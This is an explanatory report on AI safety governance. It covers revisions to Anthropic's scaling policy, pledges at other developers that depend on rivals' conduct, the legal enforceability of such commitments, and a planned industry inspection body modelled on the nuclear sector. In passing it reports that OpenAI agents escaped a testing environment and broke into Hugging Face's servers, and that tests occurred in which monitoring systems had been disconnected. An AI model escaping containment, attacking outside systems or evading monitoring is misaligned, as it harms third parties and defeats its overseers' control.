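Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". This resembles the old promise, but it has no threshold and leaves the judgement entirely to the company. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an international agreement.

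### Promises that depend on competitors

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

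Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was conditional too. The company described some of its measures as industry-wide recommendations, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them. In its framework from the same month, Meta promised to stop developing a model if the company could not control a critical risk. But Meta tied its thresholds to whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that a rival's model already posed arguably would not count.

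Anthropic's appendix covers three situations:

- If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained.
- If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

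None of these covers a close race with a careless rival, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. Anthropic now says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases.

Developers seldom know how well their rivals protect a model, and OpenAI's condition and Anthropic's appendix also treat this uncertainty in opposite ways. OpenAI's strict safeguards stay in place until it confirms that a rival has changed the danger. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only when it has good evidence about its rivals, so it is free to continue without that evidence.

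If a company's policy lets it loosen its rules when a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards, that condition is more likely to be met as the number of rivals grows. If each rival has a 10% chance of such a release in a given year, the chance that at least one occurs is 10% with one rival and about 41% with five acting independently. If all the companies have similar conditions, one release could lead all of them to loosen their rules. An agreement to hold back might prevent this, though antitrust law limits what competitors can agree to.

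### Is rewriting a promise the same as breaking it?

A company breaks a promise when it acts against a rule that is still in force, and revises a promise when it changes the rule first. A promise is conditional if it states in advance what would release the company from it. xAI appears to have broken a promise by releasing a coding model that had failed its honesty test. Anthropic revised its promises in February, and OpenAI's are conditional because they allow an exception if rivals are careless.

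A company can avoid violating its safety policy by changing each rule before breaking it, so a watchdog should compare its conduct with the old rules as well as the new ones. Anthropic's review of its first year under its safety policy gives a small example. Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it fell short. One round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month limit, and in another case the tests lacked the fixed safety margin that the policy called for. In version 2.0, the company extended the limit to six months and replaced the fixed margin with rough estimates.

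Anthropic argued, plausibly, that rushing tests made them worse, and the lapses were minor. It also deserves credit for reporting the lapses, which outsiders would have struggled to discover. But anyone judging the same conduct by the new rules would have found much less wrong with it.

When a company breaks a safety promise, outsiders learn roughly how large a sacrifice the company would not make to keep it, and that the company may ignore its other rules too. A revision is harder to interpret. A company that revises its policy seems to care enough about the wording to change it, so the current rules are probably a fair guide to its conduct over the next few months, but they are a poor guide to what it will do with a much more powerful model in two years. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, and its promise to pause lasted 29 months.

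A conditional safety pledge can be informative if outsiders can check whether the condition applies. They can see that a rival has released a model, but they may not be able to tell whether its safeguards are comparable to OpenAI's.

What a company offers in place of a dropped promise also matters. Anthropic offered its roadmap, and by 2 April it had launched the promised security research projects and finished a report on data retention. Meeting two goals in under six weeks is a good start, but goals met that fast were probably close to completion already, so its harder goals will be a better test.

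### What would make a promise harder to rewrite?

Anthropic's chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy propose changes to it. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to protect the company's public mission. Anthropic has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the company can drop a promise without warning.

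A notice period would give employees, customers and legislators time to object to a change while the old promise still applied. If Anthropic had promised 90 days' notice, its February rewrite would have taken effect in late May. That would be a real constraint on a company that considers a six-week delay substantial. The notice should apply only to loosening, so that a company could still tighten its rules at once. It would also have to cover the notice rule itself, or the company could delete that rule first. Another option is to hold each model to the version of the policy in force when its training began.

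Requiring outside consent for policy changes would be stricter. The Forest Stewardship Council's chambers have this kind of veto, but the complaint that industry uses it to block stricter rules suggests that developers should need consent only to loosen their policies. An outsider should decide what counts as loosening, because a company can describe almost any retreat as a clarification. Anthropic called its April changes "mostly clarificatory", even though they included a new definition of the threshold for AI research.

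Anthropic's trustees can already demand an external review of a Risk Report, and the company needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. They and the board must also approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would pose much of the risk anyway. Anthropic used the same argument to justify rewriting its policy. But the trustees can't veto changes to the policy itself, so the board could remove these powers after consulting them. Anthropic could require the trustees' approval for policy changes, although this would help only if they were willing to refuse.

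All these designs would make mistakes harder to correct, and Anthropic's experience with biological tests suggests that developers will make mistakes. A company could keep its technical tests easy to change and protect only its most important promises, such as the conditions under which it will stop.

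## When does a voluntary AI commitment become legally enforceable?

A voluntary commitment becomes enforceable when a statute requires the company to keep it, or when the commitment misleads customers or investors. California has had such a statute since January 2026, but it lets each developer rewrite its commitment. Deception and securities laws can cost a company far more, but they punish false statements, so a company can reduce the risk by promising less.

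| Law | Who can act | What they must show | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | The company broke its own framework, missed a required report or made a materially misleading statement | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The company broke the Act intentionally or negligently | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
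| Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
| State consumer law | State attorneys general, and often consumers | Usually a similar kind of deception | Varies; in Florida, generally $10,000 per wilful violation |
| Federal securities law | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | A materially false statement, and in many cases intent or recklessness | Investors' losses, plus SEC penalties |

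### Laws that require a company to follow its own framework

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

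In SB 53, the words "comply with" turn a developer's promise into a legal duty. The law also sets deadlines that the earlier pledges lacked. A developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 before publishing its model card, a delay that would be much harder to defend under this rule.

Other reports go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers normally send it a quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally, and they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. These reports are exempt from public records requests, so a watchdog group can't use them to check a company's claims. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties, but the section on fines covers only the large ones.

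Legislators weakened SB 53, California's AI safety law, before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. The law did not cover the most serious incident of its first year, in which OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called that gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A new California bill, the Assure Act, would cover more companies and place outside auditors in the largest ones (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

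New York's RAISE Act has the same thresholds as SB 53 and will also require large developers to follow their published frameworks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the main differences from SB 53 are that companies will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the companies, will be able to write further rules. Private citizens can't sue under the act, and it doesn't protect whistleblowers.

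SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, and only this part of the law lets someone other than the attorney general go to court. An employee who works on the risk of critical safety incidents can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report.

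The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but doesn't mention outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed in the dispute over contacts with METR, might therefore have no claim under it even if he was dismissed because of those contacts. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

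### What stops a company from weakening its framework?

Very little in SB 53 stops a developer from weakening its own safety framework. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the change can take effect before publication. Anthropic's own policy is stricter, since it requires publication by the day a new version takes effect. A later change presumably wouldn't excuse an earlier breach, but a company that expects to breach a commitment can change it first.

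The law also sets no minimum level of safety. A framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, outside assessment and the security of model weights. A company could perhaps satisfy this requirement by writing that it will decide each case on its merits. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes how detailed frameworks should be as one of the choices California faces in carrying out the law. New York's new office might be able to demand more through its rules.

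A company can also leave its stronger promises out of the document it is legally required to follow. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later it dropped its promise to pause, which was in the voluntary policy, so California may never have been able to enforce that promise.

One argument for this flexibility is that AI changes faster than detailed rules can, which is why AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. That argument is stronger for technical tests than for promises to stop.

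### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what he considered onerous state AI laws. The order does not cancel any of those laws, as the law firm Baker Botts points out, but it led the Justice Department to set up a task force in January to challenge them in court. One theory is that laws like SB 53 violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* describes the task force's constitutional theories as fragile or untested.

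The department has since joined a suit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considers a request to block it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. The case shows that a federal challenge can suspend a state law in practice before any judge rules on it, though it doesn't concern safety frameworks.

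Congress could override state laws, including SB 53, which does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal from June. In exchange for the freeze, the bill would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), but House Democrats rejected it within hours. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models. Replacing SB 53 with the Senate draft would probably make developers' legal duties stricter. The effect of the House version is harder to judge, because audits are useful only if there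 is a standard to audit against.

### The first alleged breach

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards it had promised. The law made this apparent broken promise a possible offence as well.

OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It argued, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), that its framework was ambiguous and that the model had limited independence, which it said its internal Safety Advisory Group had confirmed. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release.

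SB 53 excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable. The section on failing to follow a framework has no such exception, so an honest mistake about what the framework required might not protect OpenAI. But a court would first have to decide what the framework did require. SB 53 gives no rule for choosing between OpenAI's reading and a critic's, so OpenAI could still win if the framework is ambiguous.

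Only the attorney general can bring the case, and the office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, describe it honestly and follow it until the company changes it.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties directly on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties, which apply whether or not a company signs it.

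Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A company that signs the code can show compliance more easily. The European Commission said it would focus on whether signatories were following the code, while other companies would have to justify their own methods and could expect more requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Meta did not sign, so it does not get these advantages, but it must still comply with the law.

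A company gains less by rewriting its safety framework in Europe than in California. The code sets out what a framework must contain, and signatories must give the Commission's AI Office access to it and to later updates. More importantly, the duty to reduce systemic risk is in the Act itself. If a developer deleted a safeguard from its framework, the Commission could still find the remaining ones inadequate.

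The possible fines are also much larger. A 3% fine would be $600 million for a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion, compared with up to $1 million for one violation of SB 53. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model or restrict its sale.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission took two years to fine X after opening proceedings under the EU's law on online platforms, so its first fine over an AI model could be some time away.

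### Laws against deception

A company can also be liable for a safety claim that no statute required it to make. The FTC can prove deception without showing that the company meant to mislead anyone. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

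The FTC's investigation of AI companies became public at the end of September 2026, amid scrutiny of security incidents the companies had not previously disclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed it was looking for possible consumer protection violations. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials and records of incidents and safeguards (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*). Investigators could use these documents to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew.

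On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). An investigation isn't an accusation, and the agency may find no wrongdoing. Internal papers were decisive in the fraud case against the cigarette makers, but the public will probably see few internal papers from this investigation unless the FTC sues.

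State attorneys general have gone further and sued OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Sam Altman personally on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins by citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls, and its first numbered paragraph reads, in full, "Not so." Eight more states sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Those eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says its protections for different ages lead the industry.

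State penalties can add up because the law may count each deceptive act separately. If a Florida court found 10,000 wilful violations, the maximum penalty would be $100 million, though a court might count far fewer.

These suits concern what OpenAI told families, and the same argument would be harder to make about a frontier safety framework. Few people choose a chatbot because they have read the developer's policy on biological weapons, so a prosecutor might struggle to show that breaking a promise in that policy mattered to them. The Hugging Face attack may test this. In an August letter, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), several attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and other laws. They cited press reports of earlier warning signs, including tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected.

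### What developers tell investors

Investors have a clearer interest in safety practices, since a serious accident could destroy much of a company's value. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, investors can bring claims against it that private companies seldom face. Someone who buys shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document without proving that the company intended to deceive. For most other statements, investors must prove that the company acted intentionally or recklessly and that the falsehood caused their loss.

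Suppose a company sells $10 billion of shares, and the price falls 10% below the offer price when investors learn that it skipped safety tests it claimed to have done. The buyers could claim up to $1 billion in damages, a thousand times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

Vague promises carry much less legal risk for a company than specific factual claims. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard shareholders brought after the chief executive violated the company's ethics code. The judges treated the code as a statement of aspirations, not a guarantee that everyone would follow it. Courts would probably treat "We are committed to safety" the same way, but "we tested this model for hacking ability before release" is a factual claim that investors could prove false. Anthropic calls the items on its roadmap goals instead of commitments, which would help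 it in such a case, whatever its reason for the wording.

The SEC can also sue over false statements about AI. In 2024 it fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. Those cases concerned what the firms' technology could do, not how safe it was, but the same rule applies to claims about safety.

### Does liability make promises firmer or vaguer?

Lawyers have good reason to prefer vague promises. Suppose a developer makes ten precise commitments and has a 5% chance of accidentally missing each one in a given year. If the misses are independent, it has about a 40% chance of breaking at least one, compared with about 10% if it had made only two. A careful company can therefore face more legal risk than a careless one because it made more promises. SB 53 reduces this problem by making the fine depend on the severity of the violation, so finishing a test three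 days late should bring only a small fine, though a news report that the company had broken the law might hurt it more.

Some evidence supports the worry. OpenAI's response to the Midas complaint made its rule clearer but weaker, since fewer models would need the safeguards. In an older example, Philip Morris was facing lawsuits from smokers and the federal government when it denied to the SEC that it had admitted cigarettes cause illness.

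But the vagueness in AI frameworks can't all be due to these laws, because phrases such as "may consider" were already common before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic gave competition, not liability, as its reason for weakening its policy in February. Companies may have anticipated the laws, though, since legislators had been debating them for some time.

Liability has also made some commitments firmer. Under SB 53, large AI developers must publish something, and they must release their risk summaries on time. But each developer drafts the rules that it can later be fined for breaking. Brands in the Bangladesh Accord also accepted precise duties, which unions could enforce, but they didn't write those terms alone.

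The EU code should be a useful comparison because it specifies more of what a framework must contain. Researchers could count the measurable commitments in each developer's policies before and after the laws took effect, and check whether those commitments moved from legally binding documents into voluntary ones. With so few developers, the result would be suggestive at best, but still better evidence than the handful of examples available now.

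## Could AI developers build an inspection body like the nuclear industry's?

AI developers could set up a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and three of the largest are planning one that would do some of the same work. As planned, it would be much weaker than INPO. INPO had no legal power over utilities either, but insurers and the federal regulator could penalize companies that ignored its advice. Nobody in the United States yet does the same to AI developers.

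### What exists now

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, and Amazon and Meta had joined by May 2024. The forum writes technical reports on how to apply frontier safety frameworks, supports research and helps its members exchange warnings. Its research programme is small. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists a little over $10 million in grants through a partner fund, some of it for a test of what models know about virology.

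According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, the forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards, threats such as particular attackers, and dangerous abilities such as help with chemical weapons. One company can then fix a weakness that another has found. But the agreement is voluntary, and telling a rival about a flaw does not make a company accountable for it. The forum's own issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), treats information sharing and incident reporting as separate tools with different purposes.

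Governments also test models. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, the US does so through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, since June, through a classified benchmarking process. Several other countries have similar institutes. Developers take part in these tests voluntarily, as they do when they invite outside evaluators such as METR.

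None of these bodies can enter a developer's offices uninvited, demand its records, or require it to fix a problem or delay a release. The European Commission can demand documents and restrict sales, but only as the enforcer of a law, and only in Europe.

### The planned standards authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

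Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The fullest account of its planned tasks is in Chinese, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
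- accredit independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to do all the testing needed. The group's list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but it had not yet approached everyone on the list. Both know the subject well, but Christiano's roles suggest that few experts have no ties to the companies or their existing testers.

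The companies modeled the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) on FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokerage firms. FINRA gets its power from the law, which requires most firms that trade for the public to belong to it and puts it under SEC supervision. The developers originally wanted federal oversight too. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The companies have not said what SAFA could do to a member that ignored it, and without a law requiring membership, any member could leave.

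SAFA's tasks also differ from INPO's, because a test before release examines a model, whereas INPO's inspectors watch people run a plant. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping from a testing environment, so a check just before release could have come too late. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, where outside regulators can't see them. To catch problems at that stage, inspectors would need to see how a company runs its models day to day, including who can override a safety control.

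### What other industries suggest

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are fairly hopeful in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*. They studied aviation and nuclear power, where they think industry consortia were key to improving safety. They conclude that voluntary initiatives in AI can use companies' expertise and resources without overburdening them. They make five recommendations to industry consortia, including the Frontier Model Forum, and two to national regulators.

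Their advice includes a role for regulators, which fits the history. Peer pressure at Peach Bottom worked only after the NRC had closed the plant. Aviation also has a strong regulator. Kierans and colleagues describe how companies that write aircraft software must document their work from start to finish, and how the authorities can audit them and punish those that fall short. An AI consortium would lack that support, so the success of nuclear power and aviation may not carry over.

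*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compared seven American schemes for enforcing security standards in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found more gaps in compliance where any of four elements was weak: an organisation with enough authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. SAFA's plans cover parts of the first three, but its means of enforcement is undecided.

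They then rated four possible arrangements for AI developers.

| Arrangement | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government sets and enforces standards | High | High | High |
| Government buys only from authorised developers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certifies its own members | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Companies regulate themselves and cooperate with government | Low | Low | Low |

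Mitch and colleagues rated industry certification poorly because companies would lose little by staying out, so the standards would have to be lenient enough to attract them. They did see an advantage in companies helping to write the rules, since they may then follow them more sincerely. The ratings are judgements about schemes that nobody has tried in AI. They cover security, meaning protection against theft, misuse and sabotage, and not whether a developer has built a model that behaves dangerously by itself.

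### How AI developers differ from nuclear utilities

Nuclear utilities barely competed, so they could safely let one another's engineers inspect their plants. AI developers compete for the same customers, and their training methods are among their most valuable secrets, so OpenAI could not safely let a Google engineer study its systems for two weeks. An AI inspection body would therefore need permanent staff who worked for no member, and it would lose the benefit INPO got from visiting engineers who took good ideas back to their own plants.

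Reactors also change slowly. In a post, the blogger aashishreddy contrasts reactors, which have stable designs and physically limited ways of failing, with AI systems, which change quickly and fail in ways that engineers poorly understand. The difference is partly one of degree, since American reactors came in many designs too. But a developer may release several generations of models in the two years between INPO's visits to a plant, so AI inspectors might have to stay on site.

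AI developers also lack the utilities' pooled liability and collective insurer. If an OpenAI model caused a disaster, Anthropic would owe the victims nothing. No American agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors. If a company defied SAFA and also broke its own framework, California might fine it up to $1 million. The shutdown of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, by comparison, cost its owner about $250 million.

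Getting developers to join may be the hardest problem. Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, but none risked losing customers to uninspected Chinese reactors, as AI developers do with uninspected Chinese models. Developers of freely downloadable models also wouldn't have to join. 李 reports that SAFA's first round of assessments would probably exclude Meta and many of these developers, though it might cover them later if their models became capable enough. By then inspection might achieve little, because a company can't recall a dangerous model from everyone who has downloaded it.

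### What favours an inspection body

A body that covered only the leading American developers could inspect each of them closely and often because it would have few members. SAFA would start with three, whereas INPO dealt with 45 reactor operators in 1995. But the cigarette makers were also few, and they did not keep their promises.

The developers also share a reputation to some extent. The Hugging Face attack was OpenAI's failure, but it added urgency to a plan that also involved Anthropic and Google. A shared reputation gives each company a reason to care how the others behave. It could equally give them a reason to keep quiet about one another's accidents, so an inspection body that published nothing would be hard to trust.

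Customers could supply some of the missing pressure. A bank can usually switch to another company's AI model, so it could refuse to buy from a developer that had failed an inspection. The federal government could also require its suppliers to pass inspection, as in the second row of RAND's table. Insurers could ask for a certificate before covering a developer or a business that relies on its models.

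An inspection body could also make some existing promises easier to keep. OpenAI and Anthropic have tied parts of their safety policies to how well rivals protect their models, which neither company can easily find out. Independent inspectors could tell them whether a competitor's safeguards were comparable without revealing how the safeguards worked.

The body's rules might matter in court even if membership were voluntary. Kierans and colleagues point out that American judges decide negligence by asking what was reasonable, and can use industry standards to help determine that. A developer that ignored a widely accepted test might therefore find it harder to defend itself after an accident. Following a weak code would not guarantee protection from a lawsuit, though. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not having a working radio receiver on board, even though this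 was normal at the time, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo lost.

### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a good motive is not usually a defence. An agreement to train new models more slowly could break this rule. After Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported him. Six days later chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

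Rivals who publicly express the same opinion have not necessarily agreed to anything, so the subscribers will probably need stronger evidence than speeches. But defending a suit like theirs is expensive, and the prospect of one could make lawyers nervous about any joint safety work.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, but Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Some lawyers agree with Altman. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves developers more room to work together than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption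 but wanted guidance from regulators.

Regulators can issue guidance on which joint activities they will leave alone, but they can't stop private customers from suing, as the September suit shows. Only Congress could give developers that protection. According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), a bipartisan bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. It would help with the kind of exchange the Frontier Model Forum already runs, but apparently not with joint inspections or a joint pause.

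A broad exemption could do harm, because three dominant companies that write the rules for everyone could set requirements that only they can afford to meet. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere and so has a commercial interest, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

The legal risk depends heavily on what an inspectorate does. It should be fairly safe for its own staff to check each company against a published standard and give customers the results, because each customer could decide separately how to respond. It would be much riskier for members to agree on a training schedule or jointly refuse to deal with companies that hadn't joined. INPO sometimes persuaded utilities to keep a plant closed, and an AI body would find that power the hardest to copy without a law behind it.

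### Who could make companies listen?

One proposal is to make AI developers pay for one another's disasters, as reactor owners do. Suppose five developers each have a 2% yearly chance of causing $50 billion of damage. If each pays only for its own accidents, its expected cost is $1 billion a year. If the five split every bill equally, each still has an expected cost of $1 billion, but $800 million of it comes from the other four companies' accidents, so each has a strong reason to want its rivals inspected.

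But each company also has less reason to be careful itself, because it would pay only a fifth of the cost of its own accident. Pooling therefore improves safety only if members can find out about a careless company and punish it, which secrecy and antitrust law make difficult. Requiring the company at fault to pay a large first share would help, as would charging badly graded companies more.

Kierans and colleagues suggest another idea from the same nuclear law. A federal body would certify developers' safety practices, and a limit on liability would encourage companies to seek the certificate. They acknowledge the main objection, that capping what a company pays does not reduce the damage an accident can do. A cap might also change little for the worst accidents, since a company can't pay more than it is worth.

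A company can't lose more than it is worth, and this limit distorts its incentives. If a developer worth $100 billion had a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, a precaution that halved the chance would save the public an average of $5 billion a year but save the company only $500 million. Halving the damage instead would save the company nothing, because a $500 billion accident would still bankrupt it.

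Compulsory insurance would give a third party a reason to inspect. The nuclear insurers sent their own engineers into plants, and aashishreddy argues that premiums rewarded improvements faster than regulators could update their rules. The strongest objection is that nobody knows what to charge. Three years without a catastrophe at six developers would not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a yearly risk as high as 15% per company. Nuclear insurers also had little experience when they started in 1957, but they could work out how a reactor might fail. Victims of an AI disaster might also struggle to prove which model contributed to it. No private insurer could cover an engineered pandemic, so the government would have to bear the largest losses.

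Licensed private inspectors would need less information about catastrophes, because they could check whether a company followed specific rules. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes some groundwork already under way through Appia, a project to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can apply. The main danger is that inspectors would depend on the companies they inspect, as Gujarat's auditors did before the reforms there. The problem could be worse in AI, where an inspection firm might have only three or four possible clients and could hardly afford to lose one. Paying inspectors centrally and assigning them at random, as Gujarat's reforms did, would probably require a law.

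Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, argues that developers should not write the rules that bind them, because they might benefit from weak oversight. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards with advice from industry and never be allowed to lower them. The ban on lowering standards would prevent the kind of retreat that Anthropic made in February, but it could also lock in mistakes such as badly chosen tests. The regulator could avoid this by letting inspectors replace a faulty test with one at least as demanding, while keeping the power to stop a company that fails the new test.
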